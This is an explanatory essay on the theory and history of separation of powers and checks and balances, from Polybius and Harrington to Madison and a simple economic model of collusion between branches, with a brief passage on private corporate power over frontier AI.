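# Checks and balances in political theory and the control of powerful technologies

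## What do separation of powers and checks and balances mean?

Separation of powers and checks and balances are principles of constitutional design meant to let a government act while making it hard for the people who run it to abuse their position. Somebody has to be able to collect taxes, jail thieves and command an army, and whoever can do those things can also rob people and jail the innocent. M.J.C. Vile (1998), in *The Doctrine of the Separation of Powers and Institutional Theory*, took the central worry of Western constitutional thought to be that the government power a society needs to secure what it values can also destroy it. In the modern West, Vile was less concerned about tyrants than about sincere politicians and civil servants who solve one practical problem after another by adding to the government's reach.

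Writers have used these terms loosely. *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013), distinguishes three principles that often go by the same name. Separation of powers, in the strict sense, means giving the making, carrying out and judging of rules to different bodies because these are different tasks. Division of power means preventing any one person or body from holding too much power of any kind. Checks and balances are arrangements in which one power-holder can block another's acts or must agree to them, as when a president vetoes a bill or a senate votes on a president's nominee.

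The reasons for dividing power have little to do with what the power is for. An official with less power can do less damage, and a citizen who gets nowhere with one office can try another. Waldron notes that giving some power to a tribunal that is half court and half agency serves those purposes as well as giving it to a proper court. The constitutional lawyer Aileen Kavanagh concludes in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers* that if concentration were the only worry, a country could assign powers to its public bodies at random. Hardly anyone would accept that, because people care which body decides what. Separation of powers is the principle that deals with this question.

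Vile called the strictest version of the separation of powers the "pure doctrine". Under it, government has three branches: a legislature that makes law, an executive that carries it out and a judiciary that judges cases under it. Each branch must keep to its own function, and nobody may belong to more than one branch at a time. Vile meant this as a benchmark. Few thinkers have held so extreme a view, and fewer governments have practised it, though he counts Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution and France's 1791 constitution among the extreme cases.

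As Vile points out, the pure doctrine gives the branches no way to enforce it. They restrain one another only by existing side by side. If the executive starts deciding court cases, it has broken the doctrine, but nobody has the means to stop it. Stopping it takes something like a veto or a power of impeachment, and each of these gives one branch a limited part in another's work. A constitution with working checks therefore cannot separate the powers completely. The US Constitution combines partial separation with checks of this kind.

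### A shopkeeper's fine

Suppose a city fines shopkeepers who sell bread short of weight. It could organise the business in several ways:

| Arrangement | Separation of powers | Division of power | Checks and balances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An elected council writes the bread rules, inspectors bring charges and a magistrate judges them. Nobody can veto the council, and the magistrate must apply whatever it enacts. | Yes | Doubtful: the council can set the fine as high as it likes | No |
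| The city has twenty wards. In each, a warden writes the rules, inspects the shops and judges the shopkeepers. | No | Yes: no warden has any power outside one ward | No |
| The mayor writes the rules, brings the charges and judges them, but no fine is due until the council countersigns it. | No | Doubtful: all the council can do is refuse | Yes |

No official in the city of wardens is powerful, but a shopkeeper who has quarrelled with the local warden is still in serious trouble. The all-powerful council is a supreme legislature, which Waldron argues is compatible with separation of powers as long as its members stay out of enforcement and judging. A supreme legislature is much harder to reconcile with dividing power.

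Some mayors have held nearly all the powers of local government. *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a motorist whom the mayor of Monroeville, Ohio, had convicted of two traffic offences and fined $50 for each. The mayor presided over the village council, supervised the village's affairs, was responsible for keeping the peace and sat as judge. Fines, fees and costs from the mayor's court provided between 37% and 51% of the village's income each year from 1964 to 1968. The police chief, whom the mayor had appointed, testified to charging people under village ordinances instead of state law whenever there was a choice. The village received the fines under its ordinances but not those in state cases, which went to the county.

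As a check on the mayor, the motorist could appeal and get an entirely new trial in a county court. The majority held that this did not cure the problem, because an accused person has a right to a neutral judge at the first trial, and nothing suggested that the chance of being reversed would make the mayor less keen to convict.

The ruling is narrower than Waldron's principle. The Court repeated its earlier view that uniting executive and judicial power in one person does not by itself violate due process. It objected to the temptation that the village's finances created for the mayor. The Court distinguished the case of Xenia, another Ohio town, whose mayor also sat as judge but had only a small role in running the town. Two dissenters would have required evidence of bias in the particular case because they would not assume that mayors would disregard their oaths.

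### Waldron's argument for governing in stages

Temptation explains why a judge should not need the money, but not why there has to be a general rule first, or why an honest official should not simply deal with bad bakers on sight. Waldron looked for an answer in the classic texts and was disappointed. John Locke has one good argument, that lawmakers who also enforce the law can exempt themselves from it, but Montesquieu and James Madison mostly just assert that uniting the powers means tyranny. Waldron therefore offered his own argument.

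He quotes in a footnote a story from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham about a cadi, a judge of the kind that eighteenth-century Europeans liked to imagine in the Ottoman Empire. The cadi passes a baker's shop, finds the bread underweight and has the baker hanged. (Bentham remarked that this is a law of a sort, provided that other bakers take the hint.)

Even if the bread really was short, the cadi's method has a fault besides its severity. On Waldron's account, the cadi has skipped every step that should come between a government's wish and a person's punishment. An assembly should first debate the weight of bread in general, with no particular baker in mind, and publish a rule. Bakers then need time to learn the rule and buy better scales, while inspectors work out how to test loaves. If someone then brings a charge, the baker can answer it before a judge, who decides whether this loaf broke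 the rule. Enforcement comes last. Waldron lists ten steps in his own version but doesn't think the number matters. He calls this "articulated" governance, meaning governance with joints in it.

Governing in separate steps is more about respecting people than keeping them safe. People can oppose a rule before it is made and plan around it afterwards, and an accused baker can answer the charge before anyone takes the money. Waldron holds that this matters even when the punishment is just. His example is Voltaire, who was beaten by a nobleman's servants and then imprisoned in the Bastille for complaining. Even if Voltaire had deserved the beating, there should have been a statute, a hearing and a formal order first. Elected leaders must follow these steps too.

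So three signatures on the order to fine the baker would not be enough. A legislature that votes to punish one named baker has given its consent, which is all a check requires, but it has not legislated. The US Constitution forbids such votes, which it calls bills of attainder.

Waldron accepts that the argument has a limit, because the steps channel power without restricting it. A council can debate, publish and impartially enforce a ruinous fine, and only a veto or a constitutional right would stop it. Separate steps also may not need separate people. In the Diplock courts of Northern Ireland, which often tried criminal cases without juries during the Troubles, a single judge would issue directions to himself and make distinct findings of fact before turning to the sentence. Waldron sees some value in this "separation in thought" but thinks it too weak to rely on, because a ruler who holds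 all the powers will tend to blur them. I think the Monroeville record suggests he is right, since a mayor could have gone through every step correctly while close to half the village's income depended on the verdicts.

Kavanagh challenges the three functions themselves, observing that every branch performs all of them. Courts write rules of procedure and, in common-law countries, develop the law as they decide cases; legislatures punish contempt; ministers issue regulations. Senior British judges used to sit in the upper house of Parliament. Kavanagh proposes a division of labour instead of one function per branch. Each branch would have a role that suits its make-up and procedures, with checks and balances added. Her argument is a serious problem for Vile's pure doctrine but less so for Waldron, who accepts an agency that writes rules as long as it separates writing rules from enforcing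 them and judging cases, in procedure and as far as possible in staff.

American law on agency fines shows how staging can work in practice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, makes rules, investigates breaches and assesses penalties. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld its penalty system by eight votes to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The case concerned penalties against telephone companies, including about $57 million against AT&T, for their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the system because a company owes nothing until the Justice Department wins a fresh trial, with a jury available and no deference to the FCC's findings. Two years earlier, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court had ruled against in-house fines by the securities regulator, which could collect the money immediately. Both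 cases were decided on the right to a jury, not on separation of powers as such. The difference between them is whether the accused can have a full trial before the debt becomes binding.

A government can also make the separation of powers meaningless without merging any branches. Eoin Carolan, in *Revitalising the social foundations of the separation of powers?*, gives the example of Hungary, which lowered the retirement age for judges in the early 2010s. That removed 274 judges and left a new judicial office to fill the vacancies. The European Commission took Hungary to court and won on the ground of age discrimination, but the government kept its new judges. Waldron grants that separation of powers may be obsolete as a description of modern government, but he wants people to know what they would lose by abandoning it.

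### Public power, private power and transformative technology

Vile found at least five meanings of "power" in this literature. Two of them, the legal authority to do certain acts and the ability to get one's way, are enough to distinguish public power from private power. Public power is the power of the state and its officials, who have legal authority to make rules for everyone in a territory and can back those rules with force. Private power is the ability of a person, company or other body outside the state to get its way through what it owns or controls, such as money, jobs or a service that others cannot do without. A town's only landlord has no authority to make laws, but tenants may have to accept the landlord's terms much as they would a law.

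A transformative technology can change economic, military or political power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, a comparison common in writing about AI. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected four definitions of "transformative AI", two of which appeal to the Industrial Revolution, and found all four somewhat vague. They proposed that any transformative change must be practically irreversible, so that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. They also noted that a technology can be transformative in a narrow field. Such a technology can still affect who holds power over whom. Nuclear weapons did not spread into nearly every kind of work as electricity did, but they permanently changed war and diplomacy.

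Much of the power over advanced AI is private. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the international lawyer Simon Chesterman (2026) describes how a small number of firms decide what frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that there are perhaps four leading projects. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI in May 2026, presenting it as a new industrial revolution and asking for stricter regulation of AI companies, according to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026). Power over AI is already divided to some extent. The United States has restricted access to advanced chips through export controls, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) stresses that no organisation controls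 the whole chain from the model and its computing hardware to the system in use. But separation of powers and checks and balances developed as principles for the branches of a state, and companies have no such branches. Governments have also so far asked less of companies than of themselves. Chesterman points out that in the United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024, they committed themselves to keeping their digital legislation in line with international human rights law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

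## How did the idea of dividing power develop before 1787?

In the oldest theories of divided power, Greek and Roman writers recommended a mixed constitution, a government whose organs represent different social classes or forces, such as a monarch, the nobles and the people. Vile (1967), in *Constitutionalism and the Separation of Powers*, finds the idea in Plato, who admired Sparta's combination of two kings, a council of elders and magistrates picked by lot, and in Aristotle, who thought a mixture needed a large middle class to succeed. Every class was supposed to share in all the work of government, so that none could impose its will on the rest. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 to write the US Constitution inherited a theory that divided government by task instead. This shift took most of two thousand years, and the reasons for dividing power also changed during that time.

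### Polybius and the Roman constitution

Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, credited Rome's constitution for its conquest of nearly the whole known world in less than fifty-three years. In Book VI of *The Histories* (1923 translation), he argues that every simple form of government decays from within, as iron does from rust and timber from woodworm.

The decay happens through inheritance. A king wins obedience by being just. His descendants inherit safety and plenty along with the throne, and come to think that rulers deserve finer clothes, better food and anyone they desire. The noblest subjects overthrow them and govern well, until their own sons, who have never known misfortune or equality, turn to greed and rape. The people then drive out the nobles and rule themselves, but by their grandchildren's time nobody values equality any more. Rich men who want office bribe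 the crowd, which gets used to living at other people's expense, until a violent leader makes himself master and the cycle starts again.

Rome had put off this fate by having all three kinds of government at once. Two consuls, elected each year, commanded the armies almost without restriction. The senate controlled the treasury and dealt with foreign states. The people voted on laws, war and peace, and were the only court that could try a citizen for a crime punishable by death.

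Polybius then describes how each can obstruct the others. A consul in the field looks like a king, but his legions need corn, clothing and pay, which the senate can withhold. The senate can also replace him when his year is up, and on leaving office he must account for his actions to the people. A single tribune, an official who protects the common people, can stop the senate from even meeting. The people, in turn, have reason to be careful because the senate has the final say over public contracts for buildings, harbours and mines, in which almost everyone has some stake, and its members judge most of the large civil suits. When an enemy threatens, all three work together, and in peacetime the other two resist any one that overreaches.

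The historian Frank Walbank called Polybius's application of Greek theory to Rome a striking innovation, but found that he sometimes forced the evidence to fit his scheme. The consuls fit it worst. Vile notes, following the classicist Kurt von Fritz, that nobody can separate their interests from those of the aristocracy in this period. One of the three forces in the scheme was therefore an office rather than a separate class, and the men who held it came from the same class as the senators. Vile sees in this the beginnings of a different theory, in which institutions check one another without each having a class to represent. Polybius did not expect the arrangement to last for ever, because he thought that Rome had grown naturally and would decline naturally.

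### Machiavelli and the uses of conflict

Machiavelli, in *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*, written in the 1510s, repeats the cycle almost in full, adding that few states last long enough to complete it because a better-governed neighbour usually takes them over first. His explanation of Rome's balance is more original. He says the common people, or plebs, extracted it from the nobles piece by piece, without anyone having designed it.

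On his account, the nobles treated the plebs kindly as long as the Tarquins, Rome's exiled royal family, were alive, because they feared that mistreated plebs would side with the old kings. Once the Tarquins were dead, the nobles began to insult the plebs. Rome then needed something else to restrain the nobles, as fear of the Tarquins had, and after much uproar it created the tribunes.

Most writers had treated such uproar as Rome's great defect. Machiavelli thought that they were paying too much attention to the noise. Every republic contains a people and a nobility who want different things, he argued, and all laws favourable to liberty come from the conflict between them. When the plebs wanted a law they shut their shops, walked out of the city or refused to enlist. The senate needed soldiers, so it gave them part of what they asked for. He added that the desires of a free people rarely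 harm liberty, since they arise from oppression or the fear of it. (That is the reading in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, another English version. The older translation leaves out the "rarely" and so reverses the point.)

The plebs could bargain because Rome had armed them. Machiavelli wrote that Venice avoided unrest by keeping its common people out of its wars, and Sparta by keeping foreigners out of the country. Rome could have had fewer riots by doing the same, but it would have been weaker. He thought a state that wants a large and warlike population has to accept that it cannot fully control those people.

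Machiavelli's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He counts no more than eight or ten citizens exiled, and very few killed, in over three hundred years of tumult. But the count stops at the Gracchi, two reforming brothers who died in political violence in 133 and 121 BC, and he concedes that the same quarrels then ended Roman freedom. He also admits that Sparta and Venice, which trusted their nobles to guard liberty, kept it longer than Rome did. His evidence still supports a narrower point, that the senate made concessions when it needed something only the plebs could provide.

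### Harrington: the cake and the land

James Harrington attended Charles I in captivity and stood with him on the scaffold in 1649. Seven years later, with England lacking both a king and a House of Lords, Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana*, described what might replace them. (Oliver Cromwell's government seized the book at the printer's. Harrington got it back by appealing to Cromwell's daughter.)

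Harrington's best-known argument concerns two girls sharing a cake. One says to the other, "Divide, and I will choose." The girl with the knife knows that her friend will take the larger piece, so she cuts evenly to avoid being left with less. The result is fair even if neither girl is generous and nobody supervises them. Machiavelli's nobles and plebs had reached their settlements through shouting and strikes, but Harrington wanted a procedure in which self-interest would lead to a fair result.

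He applied this to government by imagining twenty men who form a commonwealth. About six will prove wiser than the rest, and the other fourteen will learn by listening to them. The six should therefore form a senate that debates and makes proposals. The senate should not decide, because its members' wisdom may benefit everyone but their interests are not everyone's. If it both proposed and decided, it would be like a girl who cuts a cake and then picks her own slice, which leaves the other girl little better off than if the first had kept the whole cake. The fourteen should decide or, in a large country, a representative assembly should. In a single council, the same people would divide and choose, so Harrington expected them to split into factions and scramble for shares.

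He wanted the assembly to vote without debating, because he blamed popular debate for the ruin of Athens and the turmoil in Rome. A third body, the magistracy, would carry out the laws and be accountable to the people for doing so lawfully.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because the second girl can take the bigger slice, while Harrington's assembly can only accept or refuse what the senate proposes. If the senate proposes to give nine-tenths of some conquered land to its friends and one-tenth to everybody else, and nobody gets any land if the assembly refuses, the assembly has a reason to accept. Cutting and choosing protects the chooser only when the chooser loses little by refusing. Harrington also proposed other safeguards, including elections by ballot and limited terms of office.

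Harrington also argued that a country's form of government usually depends on who owns its land. He reasoned that people need to eat, so whoever feeds them controls them, and in most countries food comes from land. If one man owns three-quarters of the land, the country will be an absolute monarchy, as Harrington believed Turkey was. If the nobles own that much, the monarch will have to share power with them. If ownership is spread so widely that no small group outweighs the people, the country will be a commonwealth. Thomas Hobbes had written that promises and laws are only words without a sword to enforce them. Harrington replied that a sword needs a hand and that an army "is a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed", so whoever owns the land ultimately controls the army.

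Harrington used this to explain the English Civil War. A statute had allowed the nobles to sell their estates, and as they sold their land, they lost the power that had supported the monarchy. His remedy was an agrarian law that would fix the distribution of land to keep it in line with the constitution. He thought money was too unstable to support a government in the same way, except in places that lived by trade, such as Holland and Genoa.

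Harrington's claim that a government must match the balance of property is hard to test as a general law. He calls a government that does not match it "violent" and says it will be short-lived, but he never says how long it could last, so a mismatch that lasts for generations need not count against him. The weaker claim, that a division of offices is unsafe if one group can feed or starve all the others, does not require such an exact law.

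### From classes to functions

The English version of the mixed constitution consisted of King, Lords and Commons. Charles I endorsed it in 1642, a few months before he went to war with Parliament. In 1649 the Commons abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords. Vile argues that this is why the separation of powers first emerged as a coherent theory in England in these years. Writers could no longer balance the classes, so they began to assign different tasks of government to different people. A tract of 1654 called this the "grand secret of liberty and good government".

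They could do so only because ideas about law had already changed. In the early Middle Ages people generally saw law as fixed custom, which a king and his council could declare but not alter, so government had one job, judging. Marsilius of Padua, writing in the fourteenth century, treated law as something that a people makes and can unmake. He wanted the people to make laws and a ruler to carry them out, but only because a few can carry out laws more conveniently than a crowd, not to limit anyone's power. Even in the seventeenth century "executive" usually meant the courts and officers who put the law into effect. The threefold division into legislature, executive and judiciary did not become established until the middle of the eighteenth century.

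The two theories conflict. Under a mixed constitution, a decision needs the consent of several bodies, each representing a social class, whereas a separation of powers gives each body its own kind of decision to make, regardless of its members' class. Vile adds that the newer theory was never entirely neutral between classes, because it assumed that ordinary people might take over the legislature and that other branches would then have to slow them down.

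### Locke and the exempt lawmaker

Waldron found only one good argument for dividing power in the early literature, in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke wanted the members of a large assembly to meet, pass laws, and then go home and live under them like everybody else. A landowner who has to pay the land tax he votes for has a reason to keep it moderate. If the members also collected the tax, they could spare their own estates and would lose that reason. Locke therefore wanted other people to execute the laws. He also had a practical reason, since a legislature can finish its work quickly but somebody has to enforce the laws all year round.

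Locke relies on the same kind of incentive as Harrington, since lawmakers must live under the laws they pass. Waldron points out how this can fail. A fanatic may gladly bear the burden of an oppressive law. Lawmakers can also target a law by race or sex so that it never affects them. And if one party controls both the legislature and the executive, its members can exempt one another, however carefully the constitution separates their offices.

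Locke made one large exception for what he called the "federative" power, which covered war, peace, alliances and all other dealings with foreigners. He thought it distinct from the power to execute the laws at home. A government can settle its subjects' duties in advance through standing laws, but such laws are much less useful to a general or an ambassador, whose best move depends on what foreigners do next. Locke therefore left these matters to the prudence of whoever was in charge. He still wanted the same person to hold both powers, because enforcing the law and fighting a war both draw on the strength of the whole society. If two people could command that strength independently, he expected "disorder and ruin".

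Under Locke's scheme, the official who enforces the law at home also commands the army, with few rules about how to use it abroad. Waldron thinks it essential that people think of the two powers as distinct, in case the lawlessness of the foreign power spreads to the domestic one. Locke's chapter provides no separate institution to keep them apart.

### Montesquieu's England

Montesquieu wrote the most famous account of the separation of powers in Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). His general principle, which Waldron quotes, is that "power must check power". He applies it in the chapter *Of the Constitution of England*, where he describes political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from feeling safe. He thought a government should be arranged so that nobody needs to fear anybody else, and that this was impossible if the same person or body makes the laws, carries them out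 and judges cases.

Waldron complains that Montesquieu's reasons for separating powers are mostly tautologies. Montesquieu warns, for example, that if judging were joined to lawmaking, the citizen's life and liberty would be exposed to arbitrary control, because the judge would then be the legislator, but this only restates the situation. He also fears that a monarch or senate might make tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically, but doesn't explain why the laws would be milder if someone else executed them. Waldron allows that Locke's point about exemption may be in the background, though readers largely have to infer it for themselves.

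Montesquieu insists that judgments should follow the letter of the law, because if they were merely the judge's opinion, people would not know their obligations. A judge who can change the law while deciding a case creates the same uncertainty. This is a real reason to separate judging from lawmaking, although Montesquieu leaves readers to connect it to his argument for separating them.

Montesquieu's ideal constitution still has social classes. A monarch holds the executive power, decides when the legislature meets and can block its encroachments. The nobles have their own hereditary chamber because, if they voted with everyone else, they would usually be outvoted and would have no interest in defending the common liberty. The nobles' chamber and the chamber representing the people can block each other. The nobles can only reject tax bills, since a hereditary body might be bribed to put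 its own interests first. The legislature cannot stop the monarch's acts, but it can examine how the laws have been carried out and have bad ministers punished.

Montesquieu considered the judiciary the weakest of the three powers, calling it "in some measure, next to nothing". He wanted cases heard by panels drawn from the people, which would sit only as long as a case required, instead of by a permanent court. Citizens would then fear the office rather than the person who held it.

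### An office with no force behind it

Montesquieu's best evidence about separated functions comes from Venice, where one body made the laws, another carried them out and a third judged cases. He granted that this moderated the government somewhat. But all the magistrates came from the same hereditary nobility, so the three bodies amounted to "almost one and the same power".

A class gave a power-holder a motive to resist, because its members had something to lose, and it could also provide the means. A Roman tribune had no troops, but he could bring the senate to a halt because thousands of men who supported him might refuse to enlist. The senators could have ignored an official who had the same legal power but no such support. A theory of functions risks missing this, because it can assign a task to each body without explaining why a stronger body would tolerate a weaker one's interference.

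There were still good reasons to give up the class basis. A mixed constitution protects people roughly in proportion to the trouble they can cause. Montesquieu's hereditary chamber exists partly to preserve privileges that he admits the people resent, and he would have denied the vote to anyone he considered too low in position to have a will of their own. Someone without land, weapons or allies gets very little from a balance of social forces but may get a lot from an impartial judge. Balanced forces can also fight each other, and Harrington himself warned that where nobles and people each own about half the land, one must eventually "eat out the other".

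Leverage can also come from a function of government rather than from class. The Roman senate controlled the treasury, so it could withhold corn from a consul, who had no other way to feed his men. Montesquieu's panel of judges has nothing comparable to withhold. It can refuse to convict, but it relies on others to release the prisoner. Control of the treasury gives leverage only while the army has no other source of money, as Harrington implied in his remark about the army's belly. By the first century BC, Roman generals could pay their soldiers out of conquest. When the senate ordered Julius Caesar to give up his army in 49 BC, he had the wealth of Gaul to pay it with, and he marched on Rome.

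## How can a check on power enforce itself?

A Roman tribune could obstruct the senate because the plebs might refuse to fight. The Americans who wrote the 1787 constitution had no king or hereditary nobles to balance against the people. *The Rise and Fall of the "Doctrine" of Separation of Powers* (Kurland, 1986) quotes the historian Gordon Wood's judgement that they kept the form of the old balanced constitution but removed the social classes that had been its substance. The president, senators and representatives would all owe their positions, directly or indirectly, to the same public. Without separate classes backing them, these officeholders needed some other reason to resist one another.

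James Madison, a leading delegate at the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, thought the office itself could supply that reason. He made his argument in early 1788 in numbers 47, 48 and 51 of *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays defending the draft Constitution to the people of New York.

### Parchment barriers

Opponents of the draft US Constitution complained that it mixed the branches, for example by letting the president veto bills and the Senate try impeachments. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 47*, agreed about the danger, calling the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if those holding it were elected. But he denied that a partial mixture amounted to accumulation. Montesquieu had taken England as his model, and the English king could veto laws and appoint judges. Madison inferred that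 Montesquieu objected only to one body holding the whole power of two branches.

Madison then reviewed the state constitutions, leaving out Rhode Island and Connecticut because theirs predated the Revolution. None kept the branches completely apart, and some that required separation in the firmest terms applied it very loosely. Virginia's constitution barred anyone from exercising the powers of more than one branch at a time, yet its legislature chose the governor, the governor's council and the principal judges. New Hampshire's constitution, the newest, called for only as much separation "as the nature of a free government will admit".

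Madison still had to explain what would keep a partial mixture of powers from becoming a complete one. Most of the states had relied on carefully describing each branch's powers. In *The Federalist 48*, Madison (1788) called these descriptions "parchment barriers" because written limits cannot by themselves stop a stronger branch from crossing them.

Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, said that all the powers of the state's government had ended up with its legislature. He thought its 173 members could be as oppressive as one despot. The constitution required the branches to stay separate, but judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. They were unlikely to object if the legislature took over their work, and if they did, it could pass an act that bound them.

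Pennsylvania had a council of censors to report on whether the government had obeyed the state constitution. When it met in 1783 and 1784, it found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to read, although the constitution required it. The legislature had also violated the right to a jury, taken over executive powers, decided cases that belonged to the courts and changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed. The executive had also broken the constitution often, though Madison attributed much of this to the war with Britain or to the legislature's wishes.

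Two states are a small sample, and Madison chose them to support his argument. Jefferson had also governed Virginia under the legislature he was criticising. The Pennsylvania evidence is stronger because the council had two opposing sides and both accepted most of the facts.

Madison thought the legislature was the branch most likely to overreach in a republic. It controlled taxation, and its powers were so broad that it could hide an encroachment on the other branches inside a complicated bill. Kurland notes that the framers never settled which branch was the greatest threat, and that others were more afraid of a president with an army.

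### Ambition against ambition

Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, proposed building the defence into the government's structure. Each branch should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another. He made an exception for judges because they need special qualifications and, with permanent tenure, soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He also argued that no branch should control another's pay, since officials who rely on a rival branch for their salaries are not really independent of it.

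Madison's main safeguard was to give officials both the constitutional means to resist and a personal motive for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Suppose that Congress passes a bill letting its own committees appoint ambassadors. A president who signs it loses influence, favours to hand out and some international standing. Even a president with no interest in constitutional theory would veto the bill to keep them. The written rule is enforced because someone with the power to enforce it would lose something if it failed.

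The defence also has to match the likely attack. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted it split into two chambers that were elected in different ways and had as little connection as possible. He also wanted to strengthen the executive, but doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to do it, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested linking the president to the weaker chamber, the Senate, so that senators would have some reason to defend the president's rights without abandoning their own branch.

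Madison added two protections outside the branches. The states and the federal government would check each other, which he called a "double security". The country would also contain so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority would be hard to form. The primary control was the government's dependence on the people through elections, and Madison called all the other checks "auxiliary precautions" in case it failed.

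The mechanism assumes that politicians gain or lose personally as their office gains or loses power. The president in the example above resists the bill because it takes something away from the presidency. A senator who cared more about a future job in the president's cabinet than about the Senate would have the same constitutional powers as other senators but would lack this reason to use them against the president.

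### Bryan's case for simple government

Four months before Madison's essay appeared, a Philadelphia newspaper published an attack on the whole approach under the name "Centinel", probably written by Samuel Bryan. *Centinel I* (Bryan, 1787) was a reply to John Adams, who had argued that good government needs three powers in balance. As Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Criticism of Checks and Balances* points out, it was not a reply to Madison, although much of it applies to both men's arguments.

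Bryan argued that a balance of three powers would need three bodies of equal strength, each with matching support in society, and with interests so distinct that no two would ever combine against the third. Adams had searched the history of government and found no example. Even if such a balance could be set up, Bryan did not expect it to last a day. People differ in talent and diligence, so one body would soon gain more power than the others, and each gain would make the next easier. He also asked how officials who care only for themselves could produce the public good by quarrelling with one another.

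Bryan's most durable objection is that dividing power makes it hard for voters to assign blame. Most people do not follow government closely. If several bodies share in every decision, some citizens will blame the senate for a bad law and others the house, and they will be too divided to remove anyone. Bryan wanted a single legislative chamber with short terms and compulsory rotation, separate from the executive and the courts, and required to wait before passing a law. Voters would then know who was responsible when something went wrong and could vote them out.

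Later research partly supports him. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten's *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993) studied elections in 19 industrial democracies and found that voters held governments to account for the economy more consistently where it was clear who was responsible for policy. Coalitions, strong second chambers and powerful opposition committees made it less clear who was responsible.

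Bryan recommended Pennsylvania's constitution as a model, but Madison used the same constitution as a warning. Printing bills in advance was one of the delays meant to make a single chamber safe, and the council of censors found that the chamber had often skipped it. Voters may know who broke a rule and still not care, or may not hear that anyone broke it. Bryan also admitted that his system needed virtuous citizens and fairly equal property, which is at least as demanding as anything Madison assumed. His argument does show that an extra check can weaken elections, which Madison himself considered the primary check.

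### Five conditions for a working check

Madison drew up no list of what a check needs. Read together with Bryan's objection and the failures in Virginia and Pennsylvania, his essays suggest five conditions:

1. **Power to block.** The checking body must be able to stop an act or withhold a consent that the act needs. A right to give advice is not enough.
2. **A motive to use it.** Blocking must serve the interests or the convictions of the people who hold the power.
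3. **Information.** They must learn of the act in time to stop it, and know who is behind it. A legislature cannot refuse money for a programme that it has never heard of.
4. **Independence in appointment and pay.** The people they are checking must not control their jobs or salaries, as Virginia's legislature controlled its judges'.
5. **The ability to survive retaliation.** Once they have blocked something, the other side must not be able to remove them, ruin them or abolish their office.

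Independence and survival overlap, but a body can have one without the other. Hungary's older judges, for example, had secure posts until the government lowered their retirement age.

The conditions can also conflict. A judge with a permanent post and a fixed salary is independent but may gain nothing personally by resisting a popular government. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 78*, as quoted by Kurland, that courts have "neither Force nor Will, but merely judgment" and need the executive's help to carry out their rulings. Judges therefore depend more than other officials on professional conviction and on other people's willingness to obey. A body that meets all five conditions can still use its power badly, by blocking a good law or by selling its consent.

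### The price of restraint

Economists have worked out when requiring a second body's consent protects the public and when it makes matters worse. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) argue that a constitution resembles an incomplete contract. It settles who will decide but cannot settle every decision in advance, which leaves room for abuse. Elections help limit the abuse, but Persson and colleagues argue that they are not enough. A small example shows the logic, using illustrative numbers that do not come from their paper.

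Suppose a lone ruler controls a treasury that receives an amount R each term. The ruler can take all of it and lose the next election, or can take a smaller amount r every term and keep winning. Future money is worth less to the ruler than money now. Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one coin received next term. Taking r every term is then worth

r + βr + β²r + … = r / (1 − β).

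The ruler will show restraint only if this is at least as much as R. Voters who want to lose as little as possible must therefore put up with

r = (1 − β)R.

If R is 100 and β is 0.9, voters must let the ruler take 10 a term. If they insisted on 5, restraint would be worth only 50 to the ruler, who would do better to take the 100 and leave. They would have to let a less patient ruler take more, such as 50 a term if β were 0.5. The example rests on generous assumptions about elections, since its voters see exactly how much the ruler takes and always carry out their threat.

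If a president and a legislature can each draw on the treasury without the other's permission, either could take the whole 100, so each must receive 10 a term to refrain from doing so. The public now loses 20. With ten such bodies, it would lose the whole 100. In *Separation of powers and accountability*, Persson and colleagues warn that separating powers can hurt voters in this way if it creates a "common pool" problem, in which several bodies spend from one fund and none of them bears the full cost. American homeowners may face a mild version of this problem when they pay separate taxes to a county, a school district and a library district, with nobody in charge of the total.

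Requiring both signatures on every payment undoes the harm that came from dividing the government. But if the president and the legislators can trust each other to steal the 100 and split it equally, the public is no better off than under the lone ruler. Each side then has 50 to gain and needs 5 a term to refrain from stealing, so the total is again 10.

To do better, voters need the two bodies to want different things. Suppose that any money the legislators approve goes to the president, and that no court would enforce a secret promise to share it. Legislators who approve the theft get nothing and lose their seats, so they refuse. The president can no longer take the 100, and the voters no longer have to pay 10 a term to prevent it. In an example this simple, the loss could fall almost to zero. In Persson and colleagues' account, the two bodies must have a conflict of interest, and policy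 must require the agreement of both.

Bribery can undo the gain. If legislators get 1 a term from their office, the office is worth 10 to them in the long run. A president who finds a reliable way to pay them 10 for their votes has 90 left to steal, and voters must allow the president 9 a term to prevent the theft. With the legislators' 1, the public's loss is back to 10. Persson and colleagues therefore add, in another version of the companion paper, that the rules for appointing officials have to prevent collusion.

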